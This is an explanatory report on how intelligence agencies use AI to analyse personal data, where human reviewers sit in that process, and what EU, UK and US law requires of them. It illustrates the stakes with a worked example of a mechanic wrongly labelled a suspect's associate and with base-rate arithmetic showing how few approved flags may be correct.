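# Human review and analyst competency in AI-assisted intelligence analysis of personal data

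## What is AI-assisted analysis of personal data, and where does a person review it?

AI-assisted analysis of personal data is the use of software to sort, label, rank and summarise information about people, to help an intelligence or security agency decide whom to look at and what to do about them. This information includes intercepted calls and messages, phone location records, photographs, travel and bank records, and social media posts. Much of the software uses machine learning, in which a program derives statistical patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. More recently, agencies have added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can describe the data in prose.

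Agencies want this software because they collect more than their staff can read. According to Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, getting through everything available would take millions of analysts. In *ai and expertise*, an essay for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's meetings, so an intelligence service gathers and interprets information for them. Software now does part of that work.

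Intelligence agencies hold bulk personal datasets, which cover many people, most of whom are of no intelligence interest. The Intercept (2016) quoted Millie Graham Wood, a legal officer at the campaign group Privacy International, as saying that the UK agencies themselves admit this about the data they gather. Analysis can therefore mislabel someone who has no connection to any threat.

Officials usually answer that worry by saying that a person checks the output. Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, said in 2026 that the models' output "will always require that human to double-, triple-check", as ExecutiveGov reported. He was talking about legal compliance. GovCIO's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* likewise describes NSA staff giving final approval that AI systems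 comply with laws and regulations. An officer can confirm that a system is lawful without asking whether its label for a particular person is true. How much the check protects that person depends on where in the process it happens and what the checker can see on the screen.

### One message, from interception to decision

In an invented example, a car mechanic sends a customer a short voice message in a regional dialect of Arabic. The mechanic says the job is done and tells the customer to bring the rest of the money on Thursday, stop using this number, and use the other number instead. The customer is under investigation for financing terrorism, but the mechanic is not under investigation at all.

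The table follows the message through a typical sequence of steps. The sequence is a composite, based mainly on *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020), a study that the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned, and *Another Layer of Opacity* (Ronja Kniep, 2019), an article on the discussion site about:intel. Real systems merge or reorder these steps. A flag is an output that singles out a person or item for human attention. The reviewer is the analyst or officer who must accept, reject or amend a flag or other output before the agency uses it.

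| Stage | What happens to the message | What a person could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | An interception system copies the audio, the time, both phone numbers and the phones' rough locations. | Nothing yet. An officer has already chosen the target or the kind of traffic to collect. |
| Filtering | Software keeps the message because the customer's number is on a watch list, and drops millions of others. | The filter's settings and totals, perhaps a sample of what it dropped. |
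| Conversion | Speech recognition produces a transcript and machine translation turns it into English. | The English text. The audio too, if the reviewer opens it and understands the dialect. |
| Matching | Software ties the mechanic's number to a name, an address and a photograph from other datasets. | A profile page with a match score. |
| Classification | Software attaches "associate of a suspect" to the mechanic. | The label, perhaps with a score and some of the records behind it. |
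| Ranking | Software places the mechanic 14th in a list of flagged people. | The top of the list. |
| Summary | A language model drafts a paragraph about the mechanic. | Fluent prose, with links to sources if the designers provided them. |
| Report | An analyst accepts, amends or rejects the draft and writes an assessment. | Any of the above that the analyst has the access and time to open. |
| Decision | An official decides whether to watch the mechanic, question him, refuse him a visa or drop the matter. | The report, in which the mechanic may take up two sentences. |

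In this example, software matches, labels and ranks the mechanic before a person considers him as an individual. Filtering and ranking also determine what that person will never consider. Supporters present this as a gain for privacy. Babuta and colleagues note that AI could reduce intrusion by cutting the amount of personal data that people read. They also report the opposing view, that the intrusion is the same whether an algorithm or a person processes the data, and add that AI may lead agencies to process material they previously lacked the capacity to process. Kniep objects that the privacy argument works only if surveillance matters solely when people see the data. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) devote a study to intrusion from automated analytics in UK national security and policing. Leaving a record unread avoids intrusion by a human reader, but it also removes a chance for a reader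 to catch a mistake.

The conversion step is easy to overlook because a transcript looks like raw evidence. Kniep pointed out in 2019 that even the best speech recognition had more trouble with regional Arabic, Russian or Mandarin than with English or French, and that secretly intercepted audio is noisy. Tools have improved since, but a reviewer who reads only the English text still has no way to notice that the software got a word wrong, and the error carries into every later stage.

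### Labels that depend on context

"Associate of a suspect" is an example of contextual classification, in which software uses surrounding data to assign a label, score or description to a person, message or event. Checking whether a phone number appears on a list requires no context, but interpreting the mechanic's message does. A demand for money and a change of phone number are each ordinary, but together, in a message to a suspect, they look suspicious.

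However, the surrounding data are only part of the surrounding circumstances. The Dstl guide questions whether data ever exist without a context, and observes that most data about people arise within one. Its example is an analyst who collects Twitter posts to learn how people in one county feel about an election, then uses them to predict votes in another. The prediction may be wrong even if the posts are genuine, because the circumstances that gave them meaning in the first county may not apply in the second.

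Software typically assigns a relationship label based on who contacts whom, how often, and whose phones are in the same place. A mechanic, a cousin, a landlord and an accomplice can all leave the same trace. Call records do not show that one of them fixes cars, that customers in that town pay in cash, or that three brothers share a phone. Analysts have long practised contact chaining, in which they start from a known suspect and work outwards through that person's contacts. An analyst doing this by hand can also mistake one kind of relationship for another, but software can apply the label to far more people, including those with no link to a suspect.

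Kniep describes Skynet, an NSA program from 2012 in which analysts trained a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, on the phone data of a few known terrorist couriers. They then applied it to the phone data of 55 million people in Pakistan. Since couriers are so rare in a population of that size, even a low error rate would produce many wrong flags. An internal NSA slide showed that the program had flagged Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Kniep argues that this was not a technical inaccuracy. Like couriers, journalists who cover armed groups may travel more than other people and communicate securely. A reviewer who checked the flag against the phone records would have found that they supported it. The reviewer also needed to know Zaidan's occupation, which the phone records did not contain.

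A judgement on whether a post supports violence depends more heavily on language. Suppose someone shares a photograph of a dead man with the Arabic word *shahid*, which translators usually render as "martyr". The word can honour a fighter or mourn a child who died in an air strike, but software that works from the English translation starts with the more menacing reading. The post might also be a quotation, a song lyric, sarcasm, or a reporter's record of what an armed group is circulating. The evidence needed to tell may be in an earlier conversation or in local knowledge that nobody wrote down. Governments appear to want such judgements at scale. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* cites press reports that in early 2025 the US government ran an "AI-fueled" programme called Catch and Revoke to review the social media accounts of student visa holders. This is the closest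 public example, although it was immigration enforcement rather than intelligence analysis.

An identity match is a claim that two records concern the same person. It can be wrong because clerks spell names differently when transliterating them from Arabic or Cyrillic, some names are very common, and a second-hand SIM card is still linked to its previous owner's history. Face matches can also be wrong because of how the system was trained. GovCIO's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, an article that covers NSA research, quotes a warning that a face recognition system trained only on people with certain hair, skin or features will behave unpredictably on anyone else. A reviewer who sees two similar photographs and a high score cannot tell from the screen whether the face belongs to a group for which the score is unreliable.

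The three kinds of label differ in how far anyone could settle them. The Dstl guide borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a definite answer that more information will supply, and mysteries, which are rooted in human behaviour and may have no answer that an analyst can know. An identity match is a puzzle because the two records either belong to one man or don't, and a passport or a fingerprint may decide it. Whether a post supports violence is closer to a mystery, and two fluent readers could disagree about it in good faith. The relationship label has elements of both. An analyst can verify that the mechanic contacted the suspect, but calling the mechanic an "associate" is an interpretation of that contact. A reviewer who verifies the contact can easily feel that they have verified the interpretation too.

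People also shape these labels well before a reviewer sees them. Kniep notes that labelled examples of terrorist couriers, unlike labelled photographs of cats, are scarce, so agencies have become interested in methods that don't need them, such as searching for anomalies. Someone then has to decide how unusual a pattern must be to count as suspicious. The reviewer sees the resulting flag but usually not that decision.

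### Written accounts

A label or score comes from a fixed menu. The reviewer knows what question the software answered, can set the answer beside the evidence, and an auditor can count how often it was wrong. A written account by a language model is harder to check, because the model also selects the sources and the framing. Consider two summaries of the same file:

- A garage owner told a customer that a repair was finished, asked for the balance in cash and passed on a new phone number.
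- A man in regular contact with a terrorist finance suspect instructed him to deliver money and to switch to a different phone.

Every sentence in both summaries could be accurate, but only the first summary uses information from a business register. A reviewer who checks each statement in the second summary against the intercept will find nothing to correct, and will learn about the garage only by looking for information the summary omits.

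The CIA uses a large language model called Osiris. In a 2024 interview with Fortune, Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, confirmed that it was the only one in use at scale that the agency had publicly disclosed. Osiris works on open-source data, meaning unclassified material that is public or commercially available. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, it writes summaries and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, said agencies might feasibly trust such tools to write routine updates and summarize fragmented reporting if people stayed involved, but urged caution about moving further too quickly.

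Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that planned AI "coworkers" would "help draft key judgments", the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment. They would also compare drafts with tradecraft standards, an agency's written rules for sound analysis, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). If the same model helped draft the judgments and checked them, the human reviewer might be the only independent check left.

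### In the loop and on the loop

With a "human in the loop", a person must approve each output before it takes effect, so the mechanic's label would stay out of his file until an analyst accepted it. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the system and can intervene but does not approve each output. The label would enter the file automatically, while a supervisor watched the totals and could pause the system if something looked odd.

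A single chain of analysis can contain both arrangements, as well as stages with neither. An agency could truthfully say that a human is in the loop because an analyst signs every report, even though nobody approves what the filter drops or how the list ranks people. The phrase is therefore of little use unless the agency names the stage it applies to. Ellis also expects that within a decade CIA officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. An officer managing a team of agents probably could not approve every intermediate label, so that arrangement looks closer to on the loop, even if the agency calls it in the loop.

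Putting a person at the right stage does not ensure good judgement. Automation bias means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, and it leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on a wrong output, for instance by copying the incorrect label "associate of a suspect" into a report about a mechanic. In an omission error, the reviewer misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, the suspect's real accomplice is ranked 400th, but the analyst reviews only the top 50 and assumes the rest are harmless. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which the reviewer rejects automated advice that is correct or more reliable than their own judgement. An analyst embarrassed by one bad face match, for instance, may dismiss the next match even though it is correct.

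All of these definitions depend on how accurate the tool is. It is sensible to rely heavily on a very accurate system, but the reviewer's job is to overrule a poor one. How often analysts agree with the software therefore can't show whether they rely on it too much or too little without knowing how often it is right, which is difficult to establish in intelligence work. Dstl's researchers found their experiments on analysts working with AI less helpful than they had hoped. Researchers seldom learn what would have happened after a different decision, and few analysts are free to be tested. Some analysts told them that working with certain AI systems felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius", which suggests that deference is not universal.

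### What is publicly known in 2026

In remarks on 30 June 2026, published as CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe spoke of "widespread adoption of AI" and a readiness to take "smart risks", and said that "only people can decide which path to follow". He named no analytic tool. Ellis said in the April speech that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and that the coworkers would help with triage and flag trends for analysts to examine. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying a Politico report, describes these as projects that the CIA tested, in areas such as data processing and translation, so they were not necessarily all in daily use. The coworkers are still planned, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) gives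 a two-year horizon for them.

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor wrote that no human was involved, and The Decoder called it "fully autonomous". Government Executive reported only that AI generated it, which leaves open whether an officer checked the report before release and whether it concerned any individual. Neither Ellis's speech, as Government Executive reported it, nor Ratcliffe's published remarks explain what a reviewer of AI output sees or how often reviewers overrule the software.

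The NSA's use of speech recognition, translation, speaker identification and Skynet is publicly known, largely through documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. Public information about its current practice consists mostly of statements about where the agency is heading. David Imbordino, head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that the agency was looking at how AI could let it "triage so much more", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

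Much less is public about the United Kingdom. After a year of research, Privacy International reported on 3 November 2026 that the country's intelligence agencies "appear to" use AI to make sense of large amounts of public and private data. It said the tools can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movement, and identify targets. According to the accompanying full study, these findings rest on limited public information, on what other countries do and on what AI tools can do. *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* notes that Britain's freedom of information law gives no access to the agencies' records.

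The firmest evidence in the account is a 2024 joint statement by the then heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, that their agencies used AI for tasks "from summarisation to ideation" and to find key information in large amounts of data. Privacy International also cites a 2021 press report of a contract with Amazon Web Services to host the agencies' data, and an extra £330 million over four years for a national security investment fund. The contract and funding show capacity and intent, but are not evidence of any particular use. Babuta and colleagues had better access in 2020, through confidential interviews across the UK national security community, but they described possible uses of AI, and omitted or sanitised some content in consultation with project partners. They judged that systems that try to predict an individual's behaviour would be of limited value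 for assessing threats, and saw more promise in tools that collate information and flag items for a person to review.

In the UK, summarisation and search are documented uses. Relationship mapping and sentiment analysis, the uses closest to the mechanic's label and the *shahid* post, are still inferences. They are reasonable because the tools exist and American agencies have used similar methods, but outsiders cannot confirm them. An overseer with access to the agencies is better placed to do so. New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) began its review by surveying public information about intelligence agencies' use of AI, and planned a further report on how the country's own services use it.

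## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

Most laws on human review apply to decisions about people rather than to the labels behind those decisions. An agency's software can label the mechanic an "associate of a suspect" without anyone having a legal duty to check the label. The duty usually arises later, when an official is about to take action against him, such as refusing him a visa. The EU, the UK and the US differ on whether a person must review the case, at what stage, who that person must be, and what makes the review more than a formality. Many of the rules do not apply to intelligence agencies.

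### The European bar on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) explain in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* that the article provides for human involvement at two different points. Someone must generally take part before the decision is made. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises. In the first two cases, the person can ask for human intervention afterwards. A public authority would normally rely on the third, for which the GDPR requires only "suitable measures" and does not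 list human intervention among them.

The meaning of "solely" matters because an officer who clicks "approve" on every output has, in some sense, taken part in the decision. EU data protection regulators addressed this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a law firm's summary of the draft, oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data. Guidelines are not legislation, but Lazcoz and de Hert report that courts have accepted the standard of meaningful intervention, though it remains hard to define.

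Two court rulings give some support to applying the rule to labels and scores. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made an automated decision when it produced a credit score, if a lender drew strongly on that score in deciding whether to do business with someone. The case concerned a private company, but the same reasoning would make a security label a decision if officials relied on it heavily enough, regardless of who signed the form. In 2020 the Hague District Court ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud. The court left open whether Article 22 applied but, as Lazcoz and de Hert note, it treated filing a risk report about someone as having a significant effect on that person's private life, even before any official had acted on the report.

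Article 22 has had little practical effect. Lazcoz and de Hert describe its 1995 predecessor as rarely enforced and easy to evade, and repeat another scholar's comparison of Article 22 to Swiss cheese. They also point out that when human involvement takes a decision outside the article, people have no right to be told about the human involved, so anyone who suspects that person approved the decision without real review has trouble proving it.

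In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a compromise text under discussion among the member states appeared to drop the Article 22 change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation.

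Police and other criminal justice authorities follow a separate law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. Those safeguards must include at least a right to human intervention, which makes the directive stricter than the GDPR on this point. But suspects can only ask a person to review a decision they know about, and the directive lets governments withhold information to protect investigations or national security.

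Articles 6 and 7 of the directive are more relevant to the mechanic's problem. Authorities must distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects and other people, including a suspect's "contacts or associates". They must also separate data based on facts from data based on personal assessments, and check the quality of data before passing them on. If a file recorded the mechanic's contact with the customer separately from the label "associate", the next reader could at least see what was still open to question. However, the directive does not require a person to do the quality check.

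### What the Court of Justice required for air passengers

The fullest legal description of a reviewer's job is in the CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a judgment on the screening of air passengers. Under the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send booking data to a passenger information unit in each country. The unit's software compares the data with databases of wanted people and with preset criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. A member of staff must review each positive result, or hit, individually and "by non-automated means" before the unit can pass it to the police or another authority.

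The Court upheld the directive by reading strict conditions into it. It reasoned that software working from unverified data produces a fairly substantial number of false positives. Governments must therefore write clear and precise rules for reviewers, and each unit must set objective criteria for the review. Reviewers must check whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the system produces discriminatory results. The unit must document the review so others can check it, and must have the staff and equipment to do the work.

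When the review finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass on the hit. The reviewer can forward a traveller's name only if there is a positive reason to suspect them, so finding nothing wrong with the hit is not enough. If an intelligence analyst had to apply that test to the mechanic, it would not be sufficient to say that the phone records support the label, because an innocent tradesman's records would look the same.

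The authority that receives a hit may not make an adverse decision based only on the automated result. It must take the reviewer's finding into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's. The affected person must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court. The authority need not disclose the criteria during the administrative procedure, but a court hearing the case must be able to examine them.

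The Court also held that the directive's reference to "pre-determined" criteria rules out machine learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight given to each one, without human intervention or review. It added that such technology could make individual review redundant, because it might be impossible to find out why the program had produced a hit. The first reason covers only systems that keep changing while in use, so it might not apply to a model that stays fixed after training. The second would seem to apply to any model whose hits nobody can explain. For example, the NSA's Skynet used a random forest, which does not change itself after training, but an analyst would still struggle to say why hundreds of decision trees had flagged a particular phone.

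The judgment covers only passenger screening. Staff review only the hits, so the required review does not catch omission errors, in which the software passes over a traveller it should have flagged. The Court did address intelligence work in one respect, because Belgian law allowed the country's security services to use the passenger data for their monitoring activities. The directive permits processing only to fight terrorist offences and serious crime, and the Court held that national law may not add other purposes.

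### The AI Act's rules on reviewers

The EU's AI Act regulates the makers of "high-risk" AI systems and the organisations that use them. The high-risk category includes many law enforcement tools. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the text as amended in July 2026, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of it.

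The European Commission's *Article 26* requires user organisations to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended law, has the same wording. This is the clearest statement in these laws of who a reviewer should be. However, neither article requires a person to approve each output. A supervisor who watches a dashboard and can press a stop button could satisfy both, so the general rule allows a human on the loop.

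Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Yet the second check would be most valuable in these areas, because a mistaken match may lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim. Article 26 still generally requires police who use a remote identification tool to search recorded footage for a particular suspect to request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative body whose decisions are binding and open to challenge in court. It also forbids adverse legal decisions based solely on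 the tool's output.

None of these duties is in effect yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, including for law enforcement. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the date they will apply.

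Intelligence agencies may never have to follow the AI Act's requirements, because the Act exempts systems intended exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission notes that the exemption applies whatever type of organisation is involved, so a private contractor can be exempt too. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) identifies two limits. First, the Act applies if the police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement. Second, the CJEU held in 2020 that the national security exception to EU law covers only purely governmental activity. Vogiatzoglou argues that EU data protection law still applies to the processing when an agency's data come from a company with obligations under EU law, such as a phone network.

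On that argument, Article 22 could apply to a label that an EU member state's intelligence service derived from telecoms records, even though the AI Act does not. The argument is plausible but untested against the Act's broad exemption, and governments have resisted this line of case law for years. The European Convention on Human Rights is a more reliable fallback because it has no general exclusion for national security, but it contains no specific rule on human review.

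### A lower test for British intelligence services

Part 4 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 applies specifically to the intelligence services. Section 96 bars them from relying solely on automated processing to take a decision that significantly affects a person. There are exceptions for consent, certain contracts, and decisions that the law requires or authorises. In the last case, the service must notify the person of the decision, and the person then has a month to ask it to reconsider or to take a new decision with human involvement.

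The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the definitions of automated decisions, and its main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. For most organisations, and for the police, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Parliament set a lower standard for the intelligence services, although people often cite the first test as the British standard. Under the amended section 96, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never used it.

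The difference matters for joint operations between police and intelligence services, because the 2025 Act lets ministers place them under Part 4. A detective in such an operation could move from the stricter test to the weaker one without changing jobs. The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, explains that police may take a significant decision by automated means alone only if the law requires or authorises it. That guidance is under review because of the Act. The new police rules also allow a force to withhold the usual safeguards from a suspect, for example on national security grounds, but the force must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement.

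Even the weaker test does not always apply, because Part 4 exempts the services from most data protection principles and individual rights, including the rules on automated decisions, where safeguarding national security requires it. A certificate signed by a minister is conclusive evidence that the exemption is needed, although an affected person can appeal to a tribunal. Equality law can impose separate duties, as it did in the 2020 Bridges case on police face recognition, but Privacy International found that agencies can also be exempt from safeguards in human rights and equality law. It concluded that the Investigatory Powers Act, the main British surveillance statute, leaves serious gaps concerning AI, and it wants outright bans on some uses, especially in automated decision-making.

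### The American "principal basis" test

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The main federal rule is Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memo sets additional safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which it defines as systems whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. These safeguards include an impact assessment, adequate training for staff, and a chance for affected people to appeal (Froude, 2026, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*). The memo also requires human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

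The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border and immigration enforcement, publishes an inventory of its AI uses. It has classified several tools as not high-impact, even though the memo presumes that tools of their kind are. Its general reason is that staff do not fully rely on the AI's output when they make decisions or take action. It gives a more specific reason for the Autonomous Surveillance Towers, made by the defence company Anduril, which scan the border, assess whether a moving object is likely to be a person, and alert agents. The department says the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item" that it was trained to detect.

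This defence has some merit. An alert does not identify the person or indicate whether they have broken the law, and an agent finds that out on the spot. In that respect, a tower's alert is less serious than a label like "associate of a suspect".

Froude, a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, objects that border agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go and whom they meet. Froude argues that this makes the system's output the principal basis for sending them, and that even an encounter without an arrest can seriously affect a migrant. The memo's wording supports this reading, because the output need only be "a" principal basis, and an agent's judgement can be another.

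Froude also discusses ELITE, an app that immigration officers use to map "potential deportation targets" in an area. The same reasoning applies more strongly here because the map identifies individuals. An officer may check every name before acting but still have chosen the neighbourhood because of the software.

Froude goes further and calls it a myth that people can independently review an AI output, since nobody can unsee what they have read. Experiments are needed to measure how strong that influence is and whether training or design can reduce it. The objection about the towers holds even if agents judge the alerts they receive very well, because it concerns the people and places they receive no alerts about. Oddly, a department that relies on human review to keep a tool out of the high-impact class no longer has to meet the memo's training and oversight requirements for those reviewers.

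The memo does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, the legal category for most intelligence and military computing, so it largely excludes analysis at the CIA and the NSA. In October 2024 the Biden White House issued a separate framework for those systems. It required training and human oversight for high-impact uses, and prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without sufficiently warning readers. If that rule applied to the AI-generated report the CIA disclosed in April 2026, readers should have received such a warning unless an officer had contributed to the analysis.

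It is doubtful whether the framework is still in force. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it and told agencies to review measures taken under that order. Neither step repealed the framework by name, but an agency that cites it in late 2026 should have to show that it still applies.

### What suppliers' contracts add

Companies that sell AI to governments can set their own conditions. *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface, quotes a term that bars anyone from "intentionally" using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. The term also covers commercially bought personal data, such as the location records that agencies can buy from data brokers. Interface reviewed intelligence law in the Netherlands, the UK, the US and Germany, and found that none has coherent rules for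 purchased data from acquisition to deletion. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could use against Americans.

The OpenAI term fills part of that gap by restricting what an agency may use the model for, but it does not require anyone to review the output. The word "intentionally" also allows for cases in which an analyst pursuing a foreign suspect comes across an American's data. The term does not protect the mechanic if he is neither American nor in the United States. He is also not a party to the contract, so enforcement would probably depend on the supplier, which may see little of what analysts do with its model on a classified network.

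### Time, evidence and proof of skill

The table compares the main texts by the four questions. The GDPR entries on who reviews and how come from the regulators' draft guidelines.

| Text | Is review required? | When? | By whom? | What makes it more than a formality? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, with three exceptions | Before a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Someone with authority and competence to change the decision | A thorough look at all relevant data |
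| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Yes, unless a law authorises automation | Before the decision, or on request if a law allows automation | Not specified | Not specified |
| CJEU ruling on passenger records | Yes, for every hit | Before the hit goes to the police | Staff of the passenger information unit | Objective criteria, written records, grounds for reasonable suspicion |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversight, usually without approval of each output | While the system is in use, from December 2027 | People with competence, training, authority and support | Power to override, and two checkers for some biometric matches |
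| UK Data Protection Act, Part 4 | An opportunity to intervene, subject to exemptions | Before a decision that significantly affects someone | Any human being | Not specified |
| US memo M-25-21 | Oversight of high-impact AI, unless waived | When output is a principal basis for a significant decision or action | Adequately trained staff | Impact assessment and a chance to appeal |

No text in the table sets a minimum time per case. The CJEU's requirement of adequate staff and equipment is the closest to one. An officer who clears 400 flags in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, which may be plenty to compare two passport numbers but is hardly enough to listen to a voice message in dialect and work out what its sender does for a living. A legal standard could account for this by tying the time allowed to the type of label.

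The rules on what evidence a reviewer must see are almost as sparse. The regulators' guidelines refer to all the relevant data, and the AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret the output. A reviewer can interpret a match score without access to the audio, photographs or business records needed to test it. Intelligence agencies also have security reasons for limiting who may see a raw intercept or learn a source's identity. The laws do not specify what a reviewer should do with a flag when they are not cleared to examine its basis.

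Skill is the hardest of the three to assess. The AI Act requires "necessary competence" but sets no examination, pass mark or refresher period. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) uses Article 14 as its main example of a duty that is hard to check with traditional compliance testing. This is partly because the article concerns what overseers understand and remain aware of. An agency can list everyone who attended a course on automation bias, but attendance is poor evidence that an analyst would notice a wrong label when busy. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective, and warns that oversight without such assessment could leave the affected people worse off. Article 26 does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many wrong outputs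 a reviewer catches.

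## What can human review correct, and what does it cost?

The more wrong outputs the software produces, the more a reviewer needs to catch. When an agency searches a large population for a few dangerous people, the software can produce far more wrong outputs than its advertised accuracy suggests.

The base rate is the share of people in the data who have the property the agency is looking for, such as belonging to a terrorist group. Sensitivity is the share of those people whom the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of the flags on the reviewer's screen that are correct. The same software can have high precision in one search and very low precision in another, because precision also depends on the base rate.

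### A search for 100 people among 10 million

In a hypothetical example, an agency runs a system over data on 10 million people, of whom 100 are of real intelligence interest, a base rate of one in 100,000. The system has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The system flags 90 of the 100 people and misses 10. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000 people. Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 flags are correct, a precision of 0.9%. A supplier could still truthfully advertise the system as 99.9% accurate, because it sorts that share of the 10 million people correctly.

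The table adds reviewers who keep 95% of the correct flags and differ only in how many wrong ones they reject.

| Review | Correct flags left | Wrong flags left | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Rejects 95% of wrong flags | About 86 | About 500 | About 15% |
| Rejects 80% of wrong flags | About 86 | About 2,000 | About 4% |

The better reviewers clear about 9,500 people, which is a large benefit, but about six in seven of the flags they approve are still wrong. An official who assumes an approved file is right because an analyst checked it will usually be mistaken.

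Such good reviewers achieve so little precision because there are about 111 wrong flags for each correct one before review. Reviewers who keep 95% of the correct flags and only 5% of the wrong ones improve the odds that a flag is correct by a factor of 95/5, or 19. If they let 20% of the wrong flags through, the factor falls to 4.75. Reaching even odds would take a factor of 111, so reviewers would have to reject more than 99% of the wrong flags while still keeping 95% of the correct ones.

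Improving the software can therefore help more than improving the reviewers. If engineers cut the false-positive rate to 0.01%, the better reviewers would receive about 1,090 flags. They would approve about 86 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, for a precision of 63%.

Searching fewer people also helps. If the agency ran the original system on 1,000 contacts of known suspects, 10 of whom were of real interest, it would expect nine correct flags and one wrong one before any human review. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because a suspect's innocent contacts resemble accomplices more than the general public does. The mechanic with the unpaid bill would be among the 1,000, and the false-positive rate for people like him could be much higher than 0.1%.

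### Ten minutes or twenty seconds

At 10 minutes a case, reviewing 10,090 flags takes about 1,680 hours, roughly a year's work for one analyst. At 20 seconds a case, it takes about 56 hours. If the agency ran the system every week and received a similar number of new flags each time, it would need more than 40 full-time analysts for the slower review and two for the faster one.

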